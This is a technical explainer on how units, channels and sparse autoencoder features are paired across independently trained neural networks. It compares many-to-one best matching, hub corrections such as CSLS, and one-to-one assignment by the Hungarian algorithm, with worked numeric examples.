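# One-to-one and many-to-one matching of units across neural networks

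## Why units must be paired before networks can be compared

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does some job well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The network computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. Each position in the new list is a unit, and the number there for a given input is the unit's activation.

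People can sometimes say what makes a unit active. For example, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) describes a unit that is active almost exactly when the previous token (a word or a piece of a word) contains a comma. Would a second network with the same design and training data but a different random start also have a comma unit? Researchers have asked versions of this question since at least 2015, when *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski et al.) compared vision networks. The answer matters partly because it helps researchers decide which units are worth explaining. A unit that appears in independent training runs probably reflects something in the data, while one that appears in only one run may be an accident of that run.

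To compare a unit in one network with its counterpart in another, we first have to choose which unit counts as the counterpart, and nothing in either network determines that choice. A matching rule is a procedure for making it. Several rules are in use, and they can lead to quite different conclusions about the same two networks.

The problem is the same for single neurons, channels of a convolutional network, and features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and this report calls them all "units". A channel is one pattern detector that the network applies at every position of an image. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to decompose a model's activations.

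### Reordering a layer changes nothing

Suppose a layer turns an input list x into z = σ(Wx + b), where σ is a simple function applied to each entry separately, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Row 7 of the weight matrix W and entry 7 of the list b belong to unit 7. The next layer multiplies z by its own weight matrix V, and column 7 of V holds the weights on unit 7.

Swapping units 7 and 12 means exchanging rows 7 and 12 of W, entries 7 and 12 of b, and columns 7 and 12 of V. The two activations trade places and so do the weights on them, so the next layer adds up the same products in a different order. If the activations are 3 and 5 and the weights on them are 2 and 10, the sum is 3·2 + 5·10 = 56 before the swap and 5·10 + 3·2 = 56 after it. The network's output stays the same for every input.

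Any reordering of the layer is a series of such swaps. Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Replacing W with PW, b with Pb and V with VPᵀ does not change the network's function, because PᵀP is the identity and σ acts on every entry in the same way. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives this derivation and credits the observation to Hecht-Nielsen (1990). An appendix to *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) explains that the argument also covers the channels of convolutional networks.

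Ainsworth and colleagues put the number of equivalent arrangements at 10^3498 for a network with three layers of 512 units, and at 10^55109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Which arrangement a training run arrives at depends only on the random seed, the number that starts the program's random-number generator. The seed fixes the initial weights and, in many set-ups, the order of the training examples. The usual ways of drawing initial weights favour no position over another. So if a 512-unit layer of network B contains a counterpart of network A's unit 7, that counterpart is equally likely to be at any of the 512 positions.

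Changes other than reordering units can also leave a network's function unchanged. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) catalogue them for networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. One that matters for matching is rescaling. When the activation function σ replaces negative inputs with zero, doubling all the weights coming into a unit and halving the weights going out doubles the unit's activations but does not change the network's output. A sensible measure of similarity between units therefore has to ignore scale.

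Duplicating a unit can also leave a network's function unchanged. If the next layer places a weight of 6 on a unit, two identical copies with weights of 2 and 4 give that layer the same input. Network A may therefore have one unit where network B has two, even though both networks compute the same function, and a one-to-one matching cannot pair both of B's units with A's unit.

### Measuring how alike two units are

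For neurons and channels the usual measure is the Pearson correlation of activations. The researcher feeds the same inputs to both networks and records, for a unit u in A and a unit v in B, the two long lists of activations. The correlation is the average, over all inputs, of

((activation of u − mean of u) / standard deviation of u) × ((activation of v − mean of v) / standard deviation of v).

The correlation runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that u and v are strongly active on the same inputs and weakly active on the same inputs. A value near 0 means that one activation is almost no help in making a linear prediction of the other. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes differences of offset and scale, so the doubling trick above does not change the correlation.

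Both networks must be run on the same large set of inputs. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens of text and five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared language models from different families on about 10 million tokens. For vision, they compared an image generator with an image recogniser by having the generator produce 50,000 images, passing the same images through the recogniser, and aligning the two sets of activations on a common spatial grid.

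SAE features allow a shortcut. An SAE exists because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the hope is that a different set of units will be cleaner. It takes an activation list h of length d from some layer of a model and computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), and then ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where training pushes ĥ to be as close to h as possible while keeping most entries of z at zero. The list z is much longer than h. In the SAEs that Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on a small language model, h has 512 entries and z has 8,192, of which only 64, 128 or 256 (depending on the SAE) may be active at once. Each entry of z is a feature. Column i of W_dec is the decoder vector of feature i: the direction in the model's activation space that the SAE adds to ĥ whenever feature i is active. *SAEVerbalizer*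 (2026) uses the name "decoder direction" for the same thing.

An SAE rewrites h as a sum of a few decoder vectors from a large dictionary. Two features are alike to the extent that their decoder vectors point the same way, which cosine similarity measures. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Pearson correlation is the same calculation on the two features' lists of activations after subtracting each list's mean. Comparing decoder vectors requires no inputs, as long as both SAEs read the same layer of the same model. If they read different models, the decoder vectors are in different spaces and their cosine is meaningless, so the features must be compared by correlating their activations instead.

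Small choices in how features are compared change the numbers. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take the absolute value of the cosine, so a feature and its exact opposite count as identical. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compare encoder vectors (the rows of W_enc) as well as decoder vectors.

SAE features have no natural order either. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a thought experiment in which the rows of an SAE's encoder matrix are shuffled and the columns of its decoder matrix are rearranged to match. The shuffled SAE has the same features and computes the same function as the original. A useful comparison should therefore find complete overlap between the two, but a position-by-position comparison would find almost none.

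The argument assumes that the seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 language models, started from the same seed. They think this probably helped another group align Gemma Scope features across neighbouring layers.

### The similarity matrix

After choosing a measure, the researcher computes it for every pair of units, which gives a table with one row for each unit of A and one column for each unit of B. For two of the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained, the table has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, or about 67 million. Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons across all layers of GPT-2 medium models, which have 98,304 neurons each, so they had about 9.7 billion correlations for each pair of models.

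A table of sixteen invented entries is enough to show how the rules work. Network A has units a1 to a4 and network B has units b1 to b4:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| a2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| a3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| a4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The matching rules work the same way whether the numbers are correlations or cosines. The labels b1 to b4 are arbitrary, since another seed could have put the same four columns in any of 24 orders. Both a1 and a2 are very similar to b1, and both a3 and a4 are fairly similar to b3, so the researcher has to decide whether one unit of B may be the partner of two units of A. There are four common ways to make this decision.

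- In a many-to-one best match, also called semi-matching, each unit of A gets its most similar unit in B, and several units of A may share a partner; Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, work this way.
- A one-to-one assignment uses no partner twice and, among all the pairings that obey this restriction, is the one with the highest total similarity, which researchers usually find with a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm.
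- Mutual nearest neighbours are pairs in which each unit is the other's most similar unit in the opposite network, and a researcher who follows this rule, as in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), discards every other pair.
- Soft matching, which Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, proposed for networks of unequal size, gives every unit a fixed total weight and allows that weight to be split among several partners.

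### Two numbers that studies report

After pairing units with a matching rule, researchers summarize the result with one of two numbers, or sometimes both. The match rate is the share of units whose similarity to their partner meets a stated threshold. The mean matched similarity is the average similarity across the pairs.

The threshold for SAE features is usually a cosine of 0.7, by convention. Gurnee and colleagues, who set their own cut-off for neurons, say that no principled threshold exists. Reporting several thresholds makes the result depend less on any one arbitrary choice. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs on networks that solve differential equations, reports the mean matched cosine and the share of pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

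Sets of pairs with the same mean similarity can have very different match rates. If four pairs each have a similarity of 0.65, their mean is 0.65 and their match rate at a threshold of 0.7 is zero. Four pairs with similarities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.35 and 0.35 have the same mean but a match rate of 50%. Real SAEs seem closer to the second case. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosine similarities of matched pairs fall into two clusters, one high and one low.

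It is easy to read one number as the other. Paulo and Belrose report that only 30% of the features of an SAE on the language model Llama 3 8B recurred under another seed. Song and colleagues report a consistency of 0.80 for SAEs on language-model activations. The 30% is a match rate and the 0.80 is a mean matched similarity, so the latter does not say that 80% of features recurred. (The SAEs were different too.)

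The match rate and the mean matched similarity both depend on the pairing rule, because they are computed only from the matrix entries that the rule selects. For example, a2 has a similarity of 0.85 with b1 and 0.30 with b2. At a threshold of 0.7, a2 counts as matched if its partner is b1 and as unmatched if its partner is b2. With four units in A and the other pairs unchanged, that choice changes the match rate by 25 percentage points and the mean matched similarity by 0.55/4, or about 0.14. The mean also rises if the rule leaves poorly matched units unpaired, because their low similarities are excluded from the average, even though the networks are no more alike.

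A statistic's name may not show which matching rule it uses. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), the "fraction paired" is the share of features whose best match exceeds 0.7, even if several features have the same best match. The study also computes a one-to-one pairing, but the "fraction paired" does not require one.

Neither number means much without its chance level, which is the match rate or mean matched similarity that the same rule returns when the two sets of units are unrelated. The chance level of the mean is usually well above zero, because the largest of several thousand entries in a row will be fairly large by luck alone. Researchers estimate chance levels by breaking the correspondence between the two sets. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one SAE's decoder vectors, which preserves the angles among them but destroys any link to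 the other SAE. After the rotation, no pair reached a similarity of 0.7.

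## Best match with reuse: many units may claim the same partner

The many-to-one best match, or semi-matching, is the simplest of the four rules: it takes the largest entry in each row of the similarity matrix. Averaging those entries gives the mean matched similarity:

score(A→B) = (1/N_A) Σ_a max_b s(a, b),

where s(a, b) is the similarity of units a and b, N_A is the number of units in A, and the sum runs over all of them. Khosla and Williams give this formula for correlations. Each unit of A has exactly one partner, but a unit of B can have several or none.

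The procedure is short:

1. Compute the similarity between one unit of A and every unit of B.
2. Keep the largest value and the label of the unit of B that produced it.
3. Repeat for the next unit of A.
4. Average the values you kept, or count the share that reach a threshold to get the match rate.

The work grows with N_A × N_B, so doubling the size of both networks quadruples it. But no row depends on any other, so a program can compute one row, keep two numbers from it and discard the rest. For SAE features, a row is one decoder vector multiplied by the other SAE's decoder matrix.

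Correlations are more awkward because every entry depends on every input. Gurnee and colleagues wanted correlations over 100 million tokens and could not store all the activations. (They put the storage at 36 petabytes. That looks like a slip, since 98,304 neurons × 100 million tokens × 4 bytes is about 39 terabytes per model, but 39 terabytes is bad enough.) They rewrote the correlation as

(Σ x_i y_i − n x̄ ȳ) / (√(Σ x_i² − n x̄²) √(Σ y_i² − n ȳ²)),

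where x_i and y_i are the activations of the two neurons on token i, x̄ and ȳ are their means, and n is the number of tokens. Every part of this is a running total that a program can update as the text goes by. For each pair of models they needed four lists with one entry per neuron, plus one table holding Σ x_i y_i for every pair of neurons. A researcher without enough memory for the whole table could fill in a few rows at a time and run the text again for the next few.

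### Two directions, two scores

Here are the best matches in the example matrix from the previous section, first for the units of A and then for the units of B:

| A to B | Similarity | B to A | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 → b1 | 0.90 | b1 → a1 | 0.90 |
| a2 → b1 | 0.85 | b2 → a1 | 0.80 |
| a3 → b3 | 0.70 | b3 → a3 | 0.70 |
| a4 → b3 | 0.65 | b4 → a3 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.775 | Mean | 0.75 |

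From A to B, b1 is the best match for both a1 and a2, and b3 is the best match for both a3 and a4. All four units of A count as matched at a threshold of 0.5. No unit of A has b2 or b4 as its best match.

The B-to-A score uses the largest entry in each column instead of each row, and it comes out lower. The match rates can differ too. At a threshold of 0.65, every unit of A has a match in B, but only three of the four units of B have a match in A. The two directions can differ because best matches need not be mutual. For example, a2's best match is b1, but b1's best match is a1.

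An unclaimed unit may still have a good counterpart. For example, b2 has a similarity of 0.80 to a1 and is unclaimed only because a1 is slightly more similar to b1. So the two unclaimed units do not show that B learned two things that A did not. Finding out whether a unit of B is missing from A requires running the rule in the other direction, by taking the largest entry in that unit's column.

A unit's row maximum is the best match that any single partner can give it. Semi-matching therefore gives the highest match rate for A that any one-partner rule could give at the same threshold, and a low rate is more informative than a high one. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of tiny networks, differing only in their seed, to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, so that each neuron had to combine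 several features. Using only the features that both networks of a pair had learned, they compared the mixture in each neuron with the mixtures in the other network. Almost every neuron's best match was below 0.5. Competition for partners cannot explain this, since reuse was allowed. The two networks had combined the same features differently in their neurons.

### The rule applied to language-model neurons

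In the best-known use of the rule on language models, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) took one of their five GPT-2 medium models, model a, as the reference. For each of its neurons, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in any layer of model b, and did the same for models c, d and e.

They also subtracted a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer of the other model by a random matrix, which replaces every neuron with a random mixture of the neurons in its layer, and found the highest correlation with any of these mixtures. Their score for neuron i, the excess correlation, is

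excess(i) = average over the four models m of [ max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ(i, mixture j) ],

where ρ is the Pearson correlation and j runs over the neurons, or the mixtures, of model m. The baseline is not a chance level in the sense of the previous section, because the mixtures come from a network that learned from the same text and so hold much of the same information. It measures how well a neuron could be matched if individual neurons were no more special than arbitrary combinations of them.

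They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Universal neurons rarely seem to match well in three of the four models and badly in the fourth, a difference that averaging could hide. The gap between their best and worst correlations across the four models averaged 0.105. The best matches also tended to be at a similar depth in the other network, even though the search covered every layer. This is some evidence that the matches weren't only due to chance from searching so many neurons.

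Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the rule to five GPT-2 small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. They scored each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four. At the last point, 11.33% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6.

Both studies used model a as the reference, and neither reports the result in the other direction or how often matched neurons shared a partner. So 1,253 is the number of neurons in model a that have a close match in the other models, and the number of distinct partners could be much smaller.

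### Why several units share a partner

The number of neurons with their own counterpart in the other model may be smaller than the number counted as universal. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons looked like near-duplicates of each other. They found 105 neurons for the token that marks the beginning of a text, and several neurons for the same letter of the alphabet. If model a has four neurons for the letter "q" and model b has one, all four will take that one as their best match and count as universal.

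Researchers have offered five possible explanations for why a network would use several neurons for one job, including that the duplicates are left over from an earlier stage of training. They compared weights and found very few literal copies, which they take as support for two of the other explanations. One is that the neurons agree on common inputs but respond to different rare ones. The other is that the neurons make independent errors, so combining them gives a more accurate result.

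A second cause is feature splitting, where a single unit in B covers what several units in A cover separately. For example, one neuron in A may respond to a word fragment when it is a whole word, and another when it is the start of a longer word. If B has a single neuron for all uses of the fragment, that neuron may be the best match for both of A's neurons.

Longon and colleagues calculate that, in an idealised case, a unit that mixes n uncorrelated features equally has a correlation of 1/√n with a unit that represents just one of them. That is 0.71 for two features, 0.58 for three and 0.50 for four. So at the usual SAE threshold of 0.7, a unit that mixes two features matches both of the single-feature units, and a unit that mixes three matches none.

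Sharing a partner is weak evidence that two units are alike. The squared similarities of uncorrelated units to any one unit add up to at most 1, so two uncorrelated units can both have a similarity of about 0.71 to the unit halfway between them, but three cannot all be that similar to one unit. If ten units of A all match b1 at 0.7 or above, they must resemble each other to some extent, and A probably has a redundant group.

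### Hubs

The third cause is that some units of B may be hubs, meaning that they have the largest entry in a great many rows. This has less to do with what the units represent, because a row always has a largest entry, even when all its entries are small. Researchers in nearest-neighbour search have studied hubs for years.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point in a data set appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. They used k = 5 and 10,000 points with random coordinates between 0 and 1. In 3 dimensions the counts were spread nearly symmetrically around the average. In 100 dimensions a few points were among the nearest neighbours of very many others, which gave the distribution a long right tail. Skewness, which measures lopsidedness and is zero for a symmetric distribution, rose from 0.12 to 5.4. Across 50 real data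 sets, the number of dimensions and the skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62.

*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) explains the mechanism for points drawn from a normal distribution. In high dimensions, two points are nearly perpendicular as seen from the centre, so the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest is therefore slightly closer to every other point. It becomes the nearest neighbour of many points, although it may still be quite far from all of them (*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs*, 2025).

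Matching units by cosine similarity or correlation ignores vector length, so differences in length can't create hubs, the units that are nearest neighbours of many others. Radovanović and colleagues used cosine distance on normally distributed points and found no skew in how often each point was among the others' nearest neighbours. Salvy and colleagues found no hubs among points spread evenly over a sphere. But hubs return when the points are spread unevenly, because a point's nearest neighbour tends to lie towards the denser region, so points in dense regions are nearest neighbours more often. Salvy and colleagues also found that projecting real data onto a sphere did not get rid of hubs.

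SAE features are spread unevenly, and Lim and colleagues found that features whose decoder vectors have close neighbours in the same SAE were more likely to recur under another seed. A feature in a crowded region might have a match within a cosine of 0.7 whether or not its real counterpart is there, so they also compared activations. The recurring features and their best matches had a median correlation of 0.90 for the two sparser kinds of SAE, while the median for the second-best matches was at most 0.03. The agreement was highest in the most crowded tenth of features, and near-duplicates within an SAE were rare. Accidental hubs therefore do not seem to explain the matches above 0.7 in those SAEs. They could still be common among the weaker maxima, which affect the mean matched similarity and the count of unclaimed units.

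### Correcting for hubs

Most corrections lower the similarity of units that are close to everything. A widely used one comes from machine translation. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, had a list of vectors for the words of each of two languages, rotated one list so that it lined up with the other, and translated each word by finding its nearest neighbour. Hubs spoiled this, because some words in the target language were the nearest neighbour of many unrelated words. Their replacement for the cosine, cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), is

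CSLS(a, b) = 2 s(a, b) − r_B(a) − r_A(b).

Here r_A(b) is the average similarity between b and its K most similar units in A, and r_B(a) is the average similarity between a and its K most similar units in B. A hub b has a high r_A(b), which lowers all its scores. For a given a, r_B(a) is the same for every candidate partner, so it can be left out when choosing one, as *Improving Word Translation via Two-Stage Contrastive Learning* (2022) observes.

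With K = 2 in the example matrix, the two highest similarities in b1's column are 0.90 and 0.85, so r_A(b1) = 0.875. For b2 they are 0.80 and 0.30, so r_A(b2) = 0.55. Without the constant term, a1 scores 2 × 0.90 − 0.875 = 0.925 with b1 and 2 × 0.80 − 0.55 = 1.05 with b2, so it moves to b2, while a2 stays with b1. By the same calculation, a3 moves to b4 (scoring 0.80, against 0.725 with b3) and a4 stays with b3. Every unit of B now has a partner. The average of the original similarities over the new pairs is 0.725, down from 0.775.

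The formula allows reuse, though by chance none remains in this small example. The choice of K also matters here, since all four units keep their old partners when K = 1. Conneau and colleagues had 200,000 words to choose from and got essentially the same accuracy with K at 5, 10 and 50.

In their tests, CSLS raised the share of English words translated correctly into Spanish from 77.4% to 81.4%, and into French from 74.9% to 81.1%. When they matched Italian sentences to English ones, the share matched correctly rose from 53.5% to 69.5%. *A Survey Of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models* describes two other corrections from the same field. CSLS is still in use, for example in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), a study of African languages that sets K = 10. The *scikit-hubness* (2019) software package measures hubs and reduces them.

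The translation results carry over to neural networks only by analogy, because translations can be checked against a bilingual dictionary and unit matches cannot. In the example, moving a1 from b1 to b2 is an improvement if b1 is merely similar to everything. But if a1 and a2 are duplicates and b1 is the true counterpart of both, the CSLS correction has replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Researchers who use CSLS should also report the original similarities of the chosen pairs, since CSLS values are on a different scale and a similarity threshold such as 0.7 does not apply to them.

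### When reuse is the right choice

Suppose you have worked out that a unit in A detects commas, and want to know whether B has a comma detector. Best match with reuse is the right rule for this. The answer doesn't depend on whether another unit of A also resembles B's comma unit, and forbidding reuse could give A's comma unit a worse partner because B's comma unit was already matched to that other unit. The rule also suits many SAE stability studies, which test whether each feature reappears under another seed, and the check by Longon and colleagues of whether their SAEs had recovered the features they had built into the data.

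The rule also handles duplicates. If A has two copies of a unit that B has only once, both copies match the one in B.

Best match with reuse misleads when the question is whether A and B have the same set of units. Suppose all 100 units of A detect commas, while the 100 units of B detect 100 different things, one of which is commas. The match rate is 100% from A to B but only 1% from B to A.

Running both directions exposes that case but not every case. If A has 99 comma units and one digit unit, and B has one comma unit and 99 digit units, the match rate is 100% in both directions. Both networks detect the same two things, which may be all a researcher wants to know, but they do so with very different proportions of units, and only the reuse counts would show this. From A to B, B's comma unit is the best match for 99 units, one digit unit is the best match for one, and the other 98 digit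 units are unclaimed.

Studies that use this rule should therefore report the scores in both directions, how many units of B are chosen by no unit of A, by one, by two and so on, and the share of B's units that go unclaimed. This takes little extra computation, because the column maxima come from the same table as the row maxima and the rest is counting partners the rule has already chosen. Counting separately for pairs above the threshold helps, because heavy reuse there suggests duplicates or splitting, while heavy reuse below it is more likely to come from hubs. The unclaimed share needs its own chance level, since some units of B would go unclaimed even if every unit of A picked its partner at random. A larger B also tends to raise the score, because it gives every unit of A more candidates.

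## One-to-one assignment by the Hungarian algorithm

A one-to-one assignment forbids reuse, so when A and B have N units each, every allowed pairing is a reordering of B's units. The task is to find the reordering with the highest total similarity:

maximise Σ_a s(a, π(a)) over all permutations π,

where π(a) is the unit of B that the reordering places opposite a. The best total divided by N is the mean matched similarity.

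This is the assignment problem. *The Hungarian method for the assignment problem* (Kuhn, 1955) describes it as assigning n people to n jobs so that the total score is as high as possible, given a score for each person at each job. Kuhn called his method Hungarian because it used the ideas of two Hungarian mathematicians, Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry. He credits François Ollivier with finding, half a century later, essentially the same algorithm in the posthumous papers of Carl Jacobi, who died in 1851.

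Trying every permutation works for four units but not for a layer of 512, which has about 10^1166 of them.

### From permutations to a linear programme

The way round this is to allow more pairings than we want. Suppose a unit of A may divide itself among several partners, and let P_ab be the fraction of a that goes to b. The fractions can't be negative, and each row and each column of P must add up to 1. We then maximise

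Σ_a Σ_b P_ab s(a, b).

This is a linear programme, meaning that the total and the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so efficient methods can solve it. A permutation is the special case in which every fraction is 0 or 1.

Splitting a unit among several partners never gives a better total than the best one-to-one matching. Khosla and Williams give the proof, which combines two known facts. The allowed tables P form a solid shape with flat sides, and its corners are exactly the permutation matrices (the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem). A linear function on such a shape always reaches its maximum at a corner, though it may reach it at other points too. So at least one of the best tables is a permutation matrix.

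In the example matrix, pairing a1 with b1, a2 with b2 and so on gives a total of 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.70 + 0.05 = 1.95. Pairing a1 with b2, a2 with b1, a3 with b4 and a4 with b3 gives 2.90. A half-and-half blend of the two gives their average, 2.425, and no blend can have a higher total than the best assignment in it. Splitting units between partners becomes useful when the networks differ in size, which is when soft matching is used.

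### Prices, and how they prove a pairing optimal

The Hungarian algorithm attaches a number to every row and every column of the similarity matrix. Call these numbers prices, u_a for rows and v_b for columns, and require that

u_a + v_b ≥ s(a, b) for every entry.

A one-to-one pairing uses each row once and each column once. If we add up the inequality over its pairs, every price therefore appears exactly once, and

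Σ_a s(a, π(a)) ≤ Σ_a u_a + Σ_b v_b.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on π, so a single valid choice of u and v gives an upper bound for all N! pairings. A pairing that reaches this bound is optimal. This happens when u_a + v_b = s(a, b) for every pair in it. Entries where this equality holds are called tight.

The algorithm starts with a ceiling that is too high and lowers it until a pairing fits:

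1. Set each row price to the largest entry in the row and each column price to zero.
2. Pair units using only tight entries. If the tight partners of some unit a already have partners, see whether those can move to other tight entries, and so on along the chain.
3. If a still has no partner, collect every row and column that the chains from a pass through. Find the smallest gap, u + v − s, between a collected row and a column outside the collection. Lower the prices of the collected rows by that gap and raise those of the collected columns by the same amount.
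4. At least one new entry is now tight, so go back to step 2. Stop when every unit has a partner.

The collection always has one more row than it has columns, so each price change lowers the ceiling by the size of the gap.

On the example matrix, the starting row prices are 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.65. Their sum is 3.10, the same as the total for best match with reuse (four times 0.775). The tight entries are a1–b1, a2–b1, a3–b3 and a4–b3. The algorithm pairs a1 with b1. It then cannot pair a2, because a2's only tight entry is with b1 and a1 has no other tight entry. The collection is a1, a2 and b1. The smallest gap is 0.10, between a1 and b2 (0.90 − 0.80), while a2's gap to b2 is 0.55. Lowering the prices of a1 and a2 by 0.10 and raising that of b1 by 0.10 makes a1–b2 tight, so the algorithm can pair a1 with b2 and a2 with b1. The ceiling is now 3.00.

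The same thing happens in the lower half. The algorithm pairs a3 with b3, which leaves a4 unmatched, and the smallest gap is again 0.10, this time between a3 and b4. After the price change, the algorithm moves a3 to b4 and pairs a4 with b3.

| Unit of A | Partner | Similarity | Row price | Partner's column price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | b2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| a2 | b1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
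| a3 | b4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| a4 | b3 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 2.90 | 2.70 | 0.20 |

The prices and the matched similarities both add up to 2.90, and none of the 16 entries exceeds the sum of its two prices, so this pairing is optimal. Its mean similarity is 0.725. No other pairing ties with it, because an optimal pairing can use only entries that equal the sum of their two prices. For b2 the only such entry is with a1, and for b4 it is with a3, which leaves b1 for a2 and b3 for a4.

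The column price of b1 is 0.10 because a second copy of b1 would let a1 return to a similarity of 0.90, raising the total by 0.10. A second copy of b2 would add nothing. A positive column price therefore marks a unit of B that several units of A compete for, much as the reuse counts do under the many-to-one rule.

The optimal pairing splits up a1 and b1, the most similar pair in the whole matrix, and a3 and b3, the most similar pair in the lower half. The units in each pair are each other's best match, but a2 and a4 have no good alternative. Keeping a1 with b1 would raise a1's similarity to its match by 0.10 and lower a2's by 0.55.

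Unlike best match with reuse, the assignment gives the same pairs and the same mean whether we start from A or from B. Its mean can't be higher than the many-to-one mean in either direction (0.775 and 0.75 here), because no unit's assigned match can score higher than its best match.

### A high total is not a high count

Researchers often run the Hungarian algorithm and then report a match rate, but the algorithm knows nothing about the threshold. It will give up a pair above the threshold if that raises the total. Take two units of a network C and two of a network D:

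| | d1 | d2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c1 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| c2 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

Pairing c1 with d1 and c2 with d2 gives a total similarity of 1.00. The other pairing gives 1.38, so the algorithm chooses it. Both of the chosen pairs fall below a threshold of 0.70, so the match rate is zero, even though the matrix contains a pair at 0.90. The mean matched similarity, 0.69, is the highest possible. Someone who saw only the match rate would conclude that the networks have no similar units.

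The running matrix has a milder version of the problem. At a threshold of 0.70, the optimal assignment has two matches out of four, with values of 0.80 and 0.85. Pairing a1 with b2, a2 with b1 and a3 with b3 would give three matches without reusing any unit, but it would leave a4 paired with b4, at 0.05, and lower the total from 2.90 to 2.40.

If the aim is to count matches, the right problem is maximum-cardinality matching. Each entry becomes "yes" if it reaches the threshold and "no" otherwise, and the task is to find the largest set of "yes" pairs that uses no unit twice. The standard method is the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm. Like the Hungarian algorithm, it uses chains in which a unit takes another unit's partner and that other unit moves to a new one, but it needs no dual variables ("prices") because all "yes" pairs count the same. The size of the resulting set gives the highest match rate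 that any one-to-one pairing could report at that threshold.

In *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem*, Kuhn starts with a yes/no version of the assignment problem, in which four people each qualify for some of four jobs, and then reduces the general problem to it. Step 2 of the algorithm above is that yes/no problem, with "tight" in place of "qualified".

Li and colleagues (2015) write that they maximise the sum of the correlations efficiently with the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, but that algorithm maximises only the number of pairs. On a full correlation matrix, where every pair is available, it could return any permutation. The error is probably in the text and not in the computation, because most units' one-to-one partner was also their best match under the many-to-one rule, which an arbitrary permutation would almost never produce.

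A simple compromise is to set every entry below the threshold to zero, run the Hungarian algorithm, and discard the pairs with a similarity of zero. On the C and D matrix this keeps the pair at 0.90, and on the running matrix it finds all three matches. It can still fall short of the maximum count, because three pairs with a similarity of 1.00 add up to more than four pairs at 0.70. This is the smallest such case at a threshold of 0.70, since two pairs add up to at most 2.00 and three add up to at least 2.10.

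*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a cut-off of zero, so that a negative cosine counts the same as no similarity. Without the cut-off, the algorithm may break up a fairly good pair to avoid a negative one elsewhere. For a similarity matrix with rows (0.50, 0.10) and (0.10, −0.40), it chooses the two pairs at 0.10, which total 0.20, over the pairs at 0.50 and −0.40, which total 0.10. With the negative entry set to zero, the second total rises to 0.50 and the algorithm keeps the pair at 0.50.

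The total also ignores how units within each network relate to each other. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the Hungarian algorithm as the common choice for SAE features, but replaces it with a rule that two features similar to each other in one SAE should have partners similar to each other in the other SAE. This makes the matching a quadratic assignment problem, because the score of each pair depends on the other pairs. No efficient exact method is known, so the study uses an approximate one.

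### Forced pairs

When A and B have the same number of units, the algorithm gives every unit a partner. If a unit in A is unlike any in B, the algorithm still pairs it with whichever unit is left over.

Li and colleagues suggest how this could happen even when two networks have learned the same thing. Suppose one network covers human faces with six filters and the other with five. Five of the six may have close counterparts, while the sixth is matched with an almost unrelated filter. Best match with reuse would let the sixth share one of the five.

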